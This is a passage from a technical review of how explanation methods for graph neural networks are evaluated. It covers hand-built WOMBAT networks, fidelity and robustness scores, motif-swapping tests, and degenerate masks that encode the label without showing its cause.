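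One of the smallest networks, for Pattern 12, detects a carbon that has exactly one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a bond to another non-hydrogen atom. In acetaldehyde (CH₃–CH=O), the middle carbon receives one message from the oxygen over the double bond and another from the CH₃ carbon over the single bond. These messages set two features, A and B, to 1. The readout reports the motif if both features are positive on the same atom.

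Larger motifs need several layers, up to seven in the biggest network. Early layers detect small fragments, and later ones check that the fragments are joined correctly.

Matuszek and colleagues tested two readouts. If P(v) is the product of atom v's final features, they are

r₁ = maximum of P(v) over all atoms

r₂ = ReLU( 1 − product over all atoms of ReLU(1 − P(v)) )

Both are positive if some atom completes the motif. The first can exceed 1, and its gradient reaches only one copy of the motif when a molecule contains several. The second, r₂, is 0 or 1 on any ordinary molecule. If any atom has P(v) = 1, its factor in the product is 0, so r₂ is 1. If every P(v) is 0, the product is 1, so r₂ is 0.

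Each network made no errors on more than five million molecules without the motif, many of them chosen to resemble it. The networks also made no errors on molecules containing the motif, but these tests were much smaller for rare motifs, with only 24 molecules for Pattern 3 and 34 for Pattern 5. For some published patterns, the networks detect a slightly relaxed version. For Pattern 2, the original and relaxed versions gave different results for the presence of the motif or its exact atoms in 74% of the molecules compared. This difference does not affect a test of faithfulness, which needs only the rule that the network follows, but it would matter to a chemist using the network as a detector.

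### Flat masks and good rankings

The table shows mean atom-level ROC-AUC over the 14 networks for molecules that contain the motif. Where a method scored only bonds, Matuszek and colleagues gave each atom the sum of its bonds' scores.

| Method | Readout r₁ | Readout r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
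| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored exactly 0.500 on 13 of the 14 networks, with no variation between molecules. A random mask would score above 0.500 on some molecules and below it on others. The constant score means every atom was tied, so these masks were blank rather than highlighting the wrong atoms. Both methods did well only on Pattern 12.

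Blank masks also pass the evenness test automatically, so PGExplainer's near-perfect result here is not evidence of improvement. It failed the test once across 140,000 molecules without a motif, compared with 98% of the time on B-XAIC.

Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings for GNNExplainer on one molecule containing Pattern 14, and none worked. The thresholds are a likely reason. If a mask halves all the features, each message in the nitrogen detector shrinks to 0.5³ = 0.125, and four of them add up to 0.5, far below the threshold of 3. Small changes to the mask then leave the output at zero, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Replacing the products with minimums didn't help on Pattern 14 either, which fits this explanation, because four half-strength messages would then add up to only 2.

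Saliency and Input × Gradient measure how the output responds to a small change in the complete molecule. With r₂, the output stays at 1 after such a change, so both methods also return blank masks. Their masks are not reliable evidence that an atom is irrelevant when the network's confidence has levelled off.

### What the end atoms don't reveal

PGExplainer has a more specific limitation. It scores a bond from the final vectors of the two atoms at its ends:

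score(u,v) = small network( z(u), z(v) )

In WOMBAT, most atoms have final vectors of all zeros, because only the atom that completes the last check stays active. A motif bond a few steps from that atom has zero vectors at both ends, and so does an irrelevant bond elsewhere in the molecule. PGExplainer therefore has to give both bonds the same score, however long it is trained.

This limits PGExplainer most on large motifs, but it doesn't fully explain the blank masks. Bonds that touch the active atom are still distinguishable, so a well-trained PGExplainer should usually beat 0.500. Training was also unreliable. On Pattern 14, Matuszek and colleagues ran PGExplainer seven times with the best settings from their search, and only one run succeeded.

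Even on Pattern 12, PGExplainer learned a slightly wrong rule. It highlighted a bond whenever one end had feature A, the double bond to oxygen. Nearly every carbon with feature A also has feature B, but an isolated formyl ion has only A. PGExplainer highlighted the ion anyway, although the network did not use this shortcut and correctly predicted no motif there.

### Tracing an error in Integrated Gradients

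With r₂, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in nearly every molecule for most patterns. The main exception was Pattern 4, where it misranked atoms in 173 of 1,137 molecules. This motif includes a nitrogen with two CH₂–CH₃ chains. In one of the failures, the nitrogen also has a CH₃ group outside the motif, and that carbon scored higher than some of the motif's atoms.

Because the weights are known, Matuszek and colleagues could find out why. The network has one path for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours and another for those with four. The extra CH₃ puts this nitrogen on the four-carbon path. When Integrated Gradients scales every feature by α, each of the three terms in a message shrinks by α, so the detector's value is

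ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is zero until α reaches about 0.91. Above that, strengthening the extra carbon raises the detector's value, and the increase passes through the later layers. The output responds once α is around 0.96. Integrated Gradients adds up these responses and credits the extra carbon, even though the network would still find the motif without it.

Counting the carbon as an error is reasonable, since the benchmark tests whether a mask finds the atoms the prediction needs. But the carbon helped activate the path the network used for this molecule, so someone who wanted a record of the computation rather than a list of required atoms might want the mask to include it. Even when every weight is known, the right kind of faithfulness depends on what the user needs.

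### Same predictions, different masks

Matuszek and colleagues built three more networks for Pattern 12. All three follow the same rule on ordinary molecules, and none made an error on a sample of a million.

One hand-set model spreads the rule over two layers and leaves a single final feature on the carbon that completes the motif. PGExplainer only has to highlight bonds that touch this carbon, and it ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested. Another model adds a layer that moves the signal from the carbon to its neighbours. Those neighbours can also have bonds outside the motif, which are hard to tell apart from the motif's bonds using the neighbours' final vectors. PGExplainer's mean ROC-AUC was still 0.983, but its ranking was perfect for only 5% of molecules.

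The last network has six layers, most of which copy the features forward. To keep a feature active, an atom needs a message from at least one neighbour, which can be outside the motif. This requirement never changes the network's answer, because every bonded atom can send such a message, but it gives Integrated Gradients extra routes for assigning credit. The Integrated Gradients ranking was perfect for 7.6% of molecules, compared with all 9,999 for the original network.

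A mask can therefore change even when the cause of the label and the predictions stay the same. Masks from different training seeds might differ for the same reason, even if the networks rely on the same atoms.

### How far the results carry over

WOMBAT's gates are unusual, so Matuszek and colleagues also set the weights of a more conventional network by hand, a version of GIN that takes bond types into account. This network detects molecules that contain both a bonded fluorine atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond, and it classified about a million molecules correctly.

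The order of the explainers changed substantially. Integrated Gradients fell to a ROC-AUC of 0.708, while GNNExplainer rose to almost the same score. Saliency was best at 0.788, yet only three of its 9,999 rankings were perfect. In this network, an oxygen atom's starting vector is all zeros, so masking its features changes nothing, although the network relies on the atom being there to receive a message. Most of the methods assigned it no importance. Matuszek and colleagues suggest that masking the connections might help, which is a point in favour of edge masks.

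The evenness test also became harder to interpret. Integrated Gradients passed it on only 15% of negative molecules, but many of these molecules contained one of the two required parts. That part raises the network's output, so highlighting it can be faithful.

Matuszek and colleagues caution against using WOMBAT to rank explainers, and the reversal on the conventional network supports that caution. Their experiments prove that particular failures can happen but don't measure how often they happen in trained networks. GNNExplainer was nearly perfect on the label-propagation network but produced blank masks on WOMBAT, so its performance depends heavily on the network being explained.

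None of the motifs contains a ring, because standard message passing can't reliably detect rings, and none contains a primary amine, the simplest form of amino group. Results on WOMBAT therefore can't show whether an explainer is wrong to highlight a carbon ring in the mutagenicity data.

All seven methods are post-hoc explainers, and the main scores are for atoms, so the results don't apply directly to the edge masks of GSAT or DIR. A closer test would fix a hand-set classifier and train only an extractor that masks its input graphs. The classifier's rule would then be known, although the extractor could still learn to pass it information in unexpected ways.

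## Deleting and swapping parts of the graph to test a mask

Researchers usually test whether a trained network relies on the highlighted edges by changing the graph and running the network again. These tests also work on data without annotated edges, but the results depend heavily on how the tester changes the graph.

### Keeping the highlighted part and deleting it

Let P be the probability that a model gives to the class it predicted for the whole graph. The two standard scores are

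Fid− = P(whole graph) − P(highlighted part alone)

Fid+ = P(whole graph) − P(whole graph without the highlighted part)

Fid− tests sufficiency, and a good mask scores close to 0. Fid+ tests necessity, and a good mask scores high.

Suppose a model gives "house" a probability of 0.95 if a graph contains a complete house and 0.33 otherwise. In the invented 20-edge graph from earlier, a mask on the six-edge house gets a Fid− of 0 and a Fid+ of 0.62, while a mask on six tree edges gets a Fid− of 0.62 and a Fid+ of 0. A mask on all 20 edges gets the same scores as the mask on the house, so it only makes sense to compare masks of similar size.

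Papers use the names Fid+ and Fid− inconsistently. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* uses them as above and combines the scores into the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses Fid+ for the formula that keeps the highlighted part, and *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) calls Fid+ "sufficiency". Some papers also use the probability of the true label instead of the predicted one, so it's worth checking the formula before comparing numbers.

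### The trouble with cut-up graphs

The main objection to these scores is that deleting edges produces a graph unlike any the model saw in training, which may be enough to change the prediction. Suppose the model in the example was trained only on graphs with at least 15 edges and gives "house" a probability of 0.33 for anything smaller. The house alone has 6 edges, and deleting any 6 edges from the full graph leaves 14. Both masks therefore get 0.62 on both scores, although the model still relies on the house in every graph of normal size.

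Real explanations can be just as small. The nitro group in Mutag, for example, has only two edges (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*). Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found that a network's internal vectors for fragments of toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones. When they scored masks by keeping only the highlighted part, random masks scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and the inverse of the true mask scored highest on a set of handwritten digits.

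These results could arise because the graphs are unfamiliar to the network or because the network doesn't use the annotated part. On BA-2Motifs it could count edges instead, and on the digits it could use the shape of the background. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

Masking can disturb a network even when the mask is correct. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied the true explanation as a mask and found that the network's vectors still moved away from those of the original graph. Multiplying a message by 0.5 cuts its squared size to a quarter, and the loss builds up over the layers. The paper suggests replacing the suppressed signal with random noise of the same size. This keeps messages at their usual strength, although the network never saw such noise in training either.

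### Removing a few edges at a time

Zheng and colleagues keep the test graphs closer to the originals. Their robust version of Fid+ deletes each highlighted edge with probability 0.1. Their robust Fid− keeps the whole highlighted part and retains each of the other edges with probability 0.9. Both measures average the change in predicted probability over 50 random samples.

The results for the model that fails on graphs with fewer than 15 edges are now much better:

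| Score | Mask on the house | Mask on six tree edges |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Fid+ (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Robust Fid− | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Robust Fid+ | 0.29 | 0.00 |

At least one of the house's six edges is deleted in 47% of the samples (1 − 0.9⁶), and each time the probability drops by 0.62. Multiplying the two gives the 0.29.

To test the scores on trained networks, Zheng and colleagues deleted up to 90% of the true explanation's edges, added up to 90% of the edges outside it, and measured how each score changed with the distance from the true explanation. Fid+ should fall as the distance grows, so its ideal correlation with distance is −1. In Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, the network labels nodes in a tree with rings or grids attached.

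| Data | Fid+, GCN | Robust Fid+, GCN | Fid+, GIN | Robust Fid+, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| Mutag | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The improvement is large, but these correlations are easier to achieve than they look because each one compares average scores at only six levels of deletion, with the share of added edges held fixed. The robust score therefore detects missing motif edges on average, but it may not rank two individual masks correctly.

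With GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores rank the masks exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalizes poorly on this task. If the network doesn't use the grid, a faithful score shouldn't match the planted answer, so the reversed ranking may accurately reflect how the network makes its predictions.

Robust fidelity doesn't solve the problem of oversized masks, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, a mask covering the whole graph gets the same robust Fid+ as a mask covering only the house, 0.29, because each house edge is still deleted 10% of the time. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that neither version of Fid+ depends on how many irrelevant edges the mask contains. They propose deleting a fixed number of highlighted edges instead. With one edge deleted, the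 house mask scores 0.62 and the whole-graph mask scores 0.19, because only 6 of the graph's 20 edges matter.

They compared the two approaches on GSAT's masks, first keeping the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. On a scale of 0 to 100, robust Fid+ barely changed, from 18 to 21, while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34. But a mask on a single house edge would also get a fixed-number score of 0.62, so one has to combine that score with a sufficiency test.

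### Keeping the mask and varying the rest

*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced OAR, which keeps the subgraph highlighted by the mask fixed and randomly adds and deletes edges elsewhere. If the mask contains what the prediction depends on, the prediction should hardly change.

OAR gives more weight to altered graphs that look like the training data. To judge this, it trains a second network to compress and rebuild graphs. Graphs that this network rebuilds badly are probably unlike the training data, so they count for less in the average. A simpler version, SimOAR, omits the second network and changes only a small share of the edges.

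Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by each score and compared each ranking with a ranking by recall of the annotated edges. The table below shows the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order, so chance is 0.5. The second row is for an earlier approach that uses a generative model to fill in the graph around the highlighted part.

| Score | BA3 | TR3 | Digits | Mutagenicity |
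|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the highlighted part | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Fill in the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Correlated parts are a particular problem for generative models. In the Mutagenicity data, molecules with chlorine also tend to contain an amino group, so a generator may add an amino group around a highlighted chlorine atom. The network then predicts "mutagenic" because of the amino group, but the prediction is wrongly attributed to the chlorine.

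OAR and SimOAR agree with recall much better than the alternatives do, though six explainers are a small sample. Recall measures plausibility, so agreement with it is evidence of faithfulness only if the networks use the annotated edges.

SimOAR could give a wrong mask a good score when the data contains a planted shortcut. Suppose the model uses the tree and the mask highlights the house. Changing a few tree edges leaves something that still looks like a tree, so the prediction stays the same and the mask scores well. Robust Fid+ would give this mask a low score, because damaging the house wouldn't change the prediction. A test that changes only the rest of the graph has to remove everything that identifies the tree to catch the error.

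### Retraining after the edges are gone

In GInX-Eval, Amara and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 10% of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tune the model on the reduced training graphs, and measure its test accuracy. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. Fine-tuning keeps the model from being tested on a kind of graph it wasn't trained on. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed edges carried information that the rest of the graph doesn't provide.

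They tested the procedure on graphs that contain either a house or a grid, using the true mask, its inverse and a random mask. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three, even when the inverse mask removed only irrelevant edges. This is good evidence that unfamiliar graphs cause errors by themselves. With fine-tuning, the inverse mask no longer reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply with the true mask after 10% of the edges were removed, and with the random mask after 20%.

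Random masks did about as well as the true mask on every annotated dataset except Benzene. Deleting 30% of the edges at random leaves a six-edge house intact only 12% of the time, which helps explain this result. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a mask unless it is clearly higher than a random mask's score. Several explainers, including Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, scored below random.

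Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the fine-tuned model can learn a different rule. Suppose the original model relies on the base and the mask correctly highlights the base. After the base is removed, fine-tuning can teach the model to use the motif instead, and accuracy may not fall at all. The mask then gets a bad score even though it was faithful to the original model. GInX-Eval therefore measures which edges carry information about the label that the rest of the graph lacks. It is most useful for checking annotations, one of the uses Amara and colleagues recommend.

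### Swapping motifs and bases

A dataset with a known generator allows a cleaner test of the original model. In Spurious-Motif, a tester can keep a house and replace its ladder with a tree or a wheel, then keep the ladder and replace the house with a cycle or a crane. Each swap gives a whole graph of the kind the generator produces. The training set includes every mismatched pairing of motif and base even when b = 0.9, so the model has already seen such graphs.

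This two-way test follows from the generator, and none of the studies in this section ran it in full. Azzolin and colleagues ran roughly half of it by keeping the highlighted part and attaching the remainder of another graph with random connections. The earlier experiment on digits with coloured corners swapped the colours but blacked out the digit, which produces an unfamiliar image. DIR swaps parts during training, but it selects those parts itself.

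For each graph, there are four possible outcomes:

| Replacing the motif | Replacing the base | What the model relies on | A mask on the motif | A mask on the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the prediction | No change | The motif | Matches the cause and the model | Matches neither |
| No change | Changes the prediction | The base | Matches only the cause | Matches only the model |
| Changes the prediction | Changes the prediction | Both | Matches the cause but only part of what the model uses | Matches only part of what the model uses |
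| No change | No change | Unclear | Matches the cause, but may not match the model | Does not match the cause, and may not match the model |

The last outcome needs another test, because a model might predict "house" whenever it detects either a house or a ladder. If the original graph has both, replacing only one won't change the prediction, so the tester should also replace both at once. If the prediction then changes, either part alone was enough to produce it. If it still doesn't change, the model may be using something the swaps didn't alter, such as the size of the graph, or "house" may be its default answer.

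Counting the outcomes graph by graph is better than averaging the two effects, because averaging would make a model that uses only the motif in 60% of graphs and only the base in the other 40% look like one that always uses both. The new prediction is also informative. If a house moves from a ladder to a tree and the prediction becomes "cycle", the motif usually paired with trees, the model has almost certainly learned the shortcut.

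The replacement base should match the original's number of nodes and edges as closely as possible, since a change in size alone can affect the prediction. Replacing one tree with another of equal size gives a useful baseline. If that often changes the prediction, the model is sensitive to details of the base unrelated to its type.

In an interpretable model, a swap can also change the mask, because the extractor processes the new graph. If the base is swapped and the mask moves onto the new base, the extractor is at least partly responsible for any change in the prediction. If the mask stays on the motif with the same scores and the prediction still changes, information about the base is reaching the classifier another way, perhaps through low-scoring edges or the node vectors.

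The test can't show which edges within the motif the model uses. To find out, the tester could choose the replacement more carefully. If the model's output changes when a five-edge cycle replaces the house, but not when a six-edge crane does, the model may be relying only on the number of edges.

Molecules are much harder to test in this way, because chemists can't attach any group to any remainder.

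### A correct mask does not make a model invariant

A model is invariant to the base if replacing the base never changes its prediction. Researchers often evaluate models designed to be invariant, such as DIR, by how well the mask matches the true subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a perfect match doesn't guarantee invariance, because changes outside the highlighted part can still alter the prediction.

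This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it identifies a real gap in how people evaluate these models. Azzolin and colleagues also derive a bound, which in simplified form is

change in average fit on new graphs ≤ mismatch with the true subgraph + lack of sufficiency

"Fit" is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The mismatch matters more if the model's output is very sensitive to small changes in the graph. A mask can make the mismatch zero without reducing the lack of sufficiency.

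The experiment used three models, GSAT, LECI and CIGA, the last two of which were designed to work on new kinds of graph. Across three synthetic datasets, the change in fit tended to be smaller when masks were both more plausible and more faithful, with a correlation of −0.83. The direction of the correlation is consistent with the bound, but there are only nine points, and because the two measures were combined, we can't tell how much faithfulness contributed.

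Changing the models' design gives more direct evidence. In one experiment, the models classified digits in colours that never appeared in training, and LECI's accuracy was 26%. When its readout gave less weight to nodes with low scores, accuracy rose to 58% and faithfulness rose from 48 to 58 out of 100. Forcing scores to be 0 or 1 and removing a node connected to the whole graph brought accuracy to 75%. These gains suggest that information from outside the mask caused many of the errors, although retraining could also have improved the masks.

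On a dataset similar to Spurious-Motif, the same change to the readout lowered GSAT's accuracy from 75% to 59% and raised its faithfulness only slightly, from 58 to 60. GSAT's masks overlapped poorly with the true motifs there, scoring about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making a model depend more on its mask helps only if the mask contains the right evidence.

### Whether the scores agree

Azzolin and colleagues show that Fid−, robust Fid− and similar scores are all versions of one formula:

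insufficiency = average difference between the original prediction and the predictions on altered graphs that keep the highlighted part

The scores differ in which alterations they allow and how they measure the resulting change. A mask may pass every deletion test but fail when a new base replaces the old one, so the choice of alterations can reverse the result.

They measured sufficiency for the three models in two ways, on familiar bases and on a new kind of base. Higher scores are better.

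| Model | Familiar bases: replace or delete | Familiar bases: delete only | New base: replace or delete | New base: delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

The top two models swap places when the alteration changes, but those differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. CIGA's rise from last place to first on the new base is more convincing evidence that a ranking from one test may not hold under another. On the coloured digits, however, the ranking was the same in every version.

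Deleting an edge can mean taking it out of the graph or keeping it and blocking its message. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares the two. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so each has a weight of 1/3. Taking two of the edges out of the graph raises the remaining message's weight to 1, while blocking two of the messages leaves it at 1/3. In GIN, which adds messages up without averaging, the two operations give identical results.

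They used Integrated Gradients to rank edges under each operation, then scored each ranking under both operations. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking scored better under the operation that produced it. An evaluator's choice of how to delete edges could therefore favour one explainer over another. With GNNExplainer, the score of a fixed ranking differed clearly between the operations in 7 of the 11 combinations.

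The result also depends on how the output is measured. With GNNExplainer's rankings on BA-2Motifs, blocking messages lowered a GCN's raw score for the predicted class more than removing edges did, but lowered the probability of that class less. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* warns that raw scores are unreliable for comparing models because the scores' scales differ between models.

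*Measuring What Matters* reports better agreement between measures. It compares eight explainers without annotated edges, using two main measures of quality. One is the share of steps at which deleting edges in the explainer's order lowers the output more than deleting them in random order. The other is the number of deletions needed to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient did well on both. But both measures use the same sequence of deletions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

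They still don't always agree. For edges in node classification, LRP beat random deletion at 75% of steps and GNNExplainer did so at 54%, close to the random baseline of 50%, yet both needed about 43 deletions to change the prediction. The benchmark also measures how similar an explainer's masks are when it runs twice on the same input, but six of the eight explainers are deterministic, so they get a perfect score however good or bad their masks are.

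*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that evaluators should justify their choice of test by what they need the explanation for. This seems right for edge masks. If someone wants to know whether a prediction would survive on a new kind of base, replacing the base is a more relevant test than deleting its edges. Agreement between tests would not show that a mask explains the model, since some masks score well on several tests without doing so.

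## Masks that carry the label without showing its cause

An interpretable graph neural network can label every graph correctly, using the right evidence, while its mask highlights something irrelevant to the label. Azzolin and colleagues call such masks degenerate explanations. They proved that several popular models can produce them while reaching the best possible value of their training objective. They also found degenerate explanations in models trained in the ordinary way, and proposed a test that catches many of the ones older tests miss.

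### Green for one class, violet for the other

Their clearest example is the red-and-blue dataset from earlier, where the label is whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The green node and the violet node in each graph have no edges.

In a graph with 12 red and 9 blue nodes, the extractor compares the counts, gives the green node a score of 1, and gives every other node a score of 0. The classifier receives only the green node and predicts "not blue". In a graph with 9 red and 12 blue nodes, the extractor highlights the violet node and the classifier predicts "blue". The classifier is always right without counting anything, because the extractor has already compared the counts and chosen the node based on the result.

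The mask reveals nothing about the cause because both nodes appear in every graph. All the information about the label comes from which node the extractor chooses to highlight. If the two classes are equally common, knowing that a graph contains a violet node gives only a 50% chance of guessing the graph's label, while knowing that the extractor highlighted that node is enough to be certain of it.

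The code is also arbitrary. If the extractor and classifier both swapped the roles of green and violet, accuracy would stay the same, so two perfectly accurate models could highlight the same node for opposite classes.

### How a selection transmits the answer

The extractor can encode the label in its mask because it processes the whole graph before it scores anything. Choosing one node out of 23 can convey up to log₂ 23, or about 4.5, bits, and a two-class label needs only one bit.

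In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed the same effect on images. They trained L2X, a method that pairs a selector with a predictor, to pass on one pixel of each handwritten digit. The predictor still identified the digit 96% of the time. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. The paper also proves that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a size penalty selects at most one feature. It can select none for one of the classes, because an empty mask can also encode a label.

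Text classifiers have the same problem, which *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) called degeneration. A selector could pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then classify each review from the word's position alone.

A mask can also leave out just part of the reason. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a marker of heart injury in the blood, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin result to choose between them, and the predictor can apply a different rule depending on the choice. The explanation then never includes the troponin result, although it matters for every patient.

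This can happen without a shortcut in the data. The violet node doesn't correlate with the label, unlike the bases in Spurious-Motif, so balancing the training data wouldn't remove the code.

Message passing limits such codes. An isolated node receives no messages, so an ordinary extractor couldn't make the violet node's score depend on the colours elsewhere. Azzolin and colleagues used networks whose layers also give each node a sum over the whole graph. Without that addition, an edge's score in a two-layer GIN can reflect only what lies within two steps of its end nodes. The extractor would then have to place its signal close to the motif, where the signal is easier to mistake for a correct explanation.

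### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers GSAT, its close relative LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. SMGNN, the model that penalizes the average score, comes from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025). For each model, some extractor and classifier together reach the lowest possible expected loss while the mask highlights one uninformative node per graph.

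The proof assumes that the graph determines the label without noise and that every graph contains the same set of special nodes, one for each class. It also assumes that the extractor can compute the label by itself, highlights at least one node, and gives only extreme scores. These scores are 0 and 1 for SMGNN and CAL, and r and 1 for the other three, where r is GSAT's preset background rate.

Under these assumptions, the classifier is always right and fully confident, so its loss is zero. In GSAT, a background node with a score of r has no penalty, and a highlighted node has a penalty of −ln r, or 0.36 when r = 0.7. The mask has to highlight something, so the lowest possible total is 0.36 times the penalty's weight. Highlighting one blue node in the earlier graph gives the same total as highlighting the violet one, while highlighting all 12 blue nodes gives 12 times as much. CAL has no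 size penalty, so its objective has the same value whether the mask highlights the violet node or all 12 blue ones.

A second theorem replaces the special nodes with small subgraphs, which don't have to occur in every graph. A degenerate mask does at least as well as the true explanation whenever its subgraphs are no larger. This extends the result to the motif benchmarks. If the classes are a house and a five-node ring, an extractor could highlight one tree edge for "ring" and two adjacent tree edges for "house". Every graph contains both patterns, and both are smaller than the motifs, so a size penalty would favour them.

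The 2025 paper proved that training of this kind favours the smallest subgraph that keeps the label. For tasks such as detecting a house, that subgraph is a good explanation, because restoring any other part of the graph can't change the label. The proof doesn't rule out the degenerate solution, because it assumes a classifier that gives the true label of whatever subgraph it receives. Such a classifier would label two tree edges as "no house". The degenerate solution requires the extractor and classifier to learn a code in which those edges stand for "house", and joint training makes this possible.

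*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, for a broad range of tasks, the information bottleneck objective allows an explanation that signals the predicted label and is otherwise independent of the graph.

These theorems prove that degenerate masks can be optimal, but they don't show how often training produces them. GSAT's masks matched the motifs almost perfectly on BA-2Motifs, although a code made of one or two tree edges would have had a smaller penalty. This is probably because training proceeds in small steps. Once the classifier starts to respond to houses, the extractor lowers the loss by highlighting houses, and switching either part to a code doesn't help unless the other switches too.

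### Testing everything between the mask and the graph

To detect degenerate masks, Azzolin and colleagues propose the extension sufficiency test (EST):

EST = maximum of d( f(G), f(G′) ) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here R is the highlighted part of the graph G, f is the whole model, and d measures the difference between two predictions. Each G′ contains all of R and any selection from the rest of G. The test rejects a mask if some G′ changes the predicted class or leaves the prediction close to undecided.

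In the graph with 12 red and 9 blue nodes, the mask highlights the green node. Removing four red nodes leaves more blue nodes than red, so the extractor switches to the violet node and the prediction changes. EST therefore rejects the mask.

The older tests can all miss this failure. Fid− keeps only the highlighted part, which here is the green node. The counts are then tied at zero, the extractor highlights green again, and the prediction stays the same, so the mask passes. The mask also passes Fid+, which deletes the highlighted part, because the classifier becomes undecided without the green node. Robust Fid− can miss the failure because it deletes only edges, which doesn't change how many nodes of each colour there are.

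Checking every G′ is impractical, since the 22 other nodes alone allow over four million combinations. Azzolin and colleagues instead draw 50 random samples, keeping each node outside the mask with probability 0.5, then each remaining edge outside the mask with the same probability. In the example, about 19% of samples have more blue nodes than red, and half of those also keep the violet node. Roughly one sample in ten changes the prediction, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one that does. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, only about one sample in a million would have more blue than red, so the test would miss the same kind of mask.

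The comparison of the tests used GSAT, DIR and SMGNN models known to give degenerate masks. The table shows the range of rejection rates across the three models. A perfect test would have a rate of 100%. Each graph in the sentiment data represents a sentence and contains one isolated comma and one isolated full stop.

| Test | Red and blue | Digits | Mutagenicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
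| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |
| Fid− | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Replace the rest | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |

EST is the only test in the table that never falls far below the best. It still misses about half the masks on the colour task, probably because many graphs have a wide gap between red and blue. More samples helped raise GSAT's rate on that task to about 65%.

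The last test in the table does poorly on the colour task because it replaces everything outside the mask with parts of another graph that has the same label. The extractor counts the new nodes, usually reaches the same answer, and highlights the same colour.

A test could also get high rejection rates by rejecting almost everything, so Azzolin and colleagues checked masks that contain all the necessary evidence, such as every red node when red is ahead. EST rejected only 1% of these on the colour task and 1–7% on the digits. Replacing the rest of the graph instead gave rejection rates of 35–93%. Some of those rejections are defensible, because five red nodes outnumber the three blue nodes in their own graph but not 30 blue nodes from another. EST only removes parts of the graph, so a pass means the mask is sufficient within that graph.

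### What ordinary training produced

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the models on their usual objectives, with settings that encouraged small masks without much loss of accuracy. On the colour task, DIR kept 1% of the nodes instead of 50%. The last three columns show the share of masks that each test rejected. Azzolin and colleagues left out DIR's results on digits and Mutagenicity because its accuracy there was poor.

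| Data | Model | Accuracy | ROC-AUC of mask | EST | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | GSAT | 100.0% | none | 59% | 12% | 6% |
| Red and blue | DIR | 98.0% | none | 70% | 28% | 30% |
| Red and blue | SMGNN | 98.9% | none | 87% | 54% | 78% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 0.825 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 0.432 | over 99% | 69% | 96% |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6% | none | 65% | 51% | 37% |
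| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9% | none | 75% | 62% | 50% |
| Sentiment | GSAT | 84.0% | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentiment | DIR | 82.5% | none | 50% | 38% | 14% |
| Sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0% | none | 4% | 2% | 4% |

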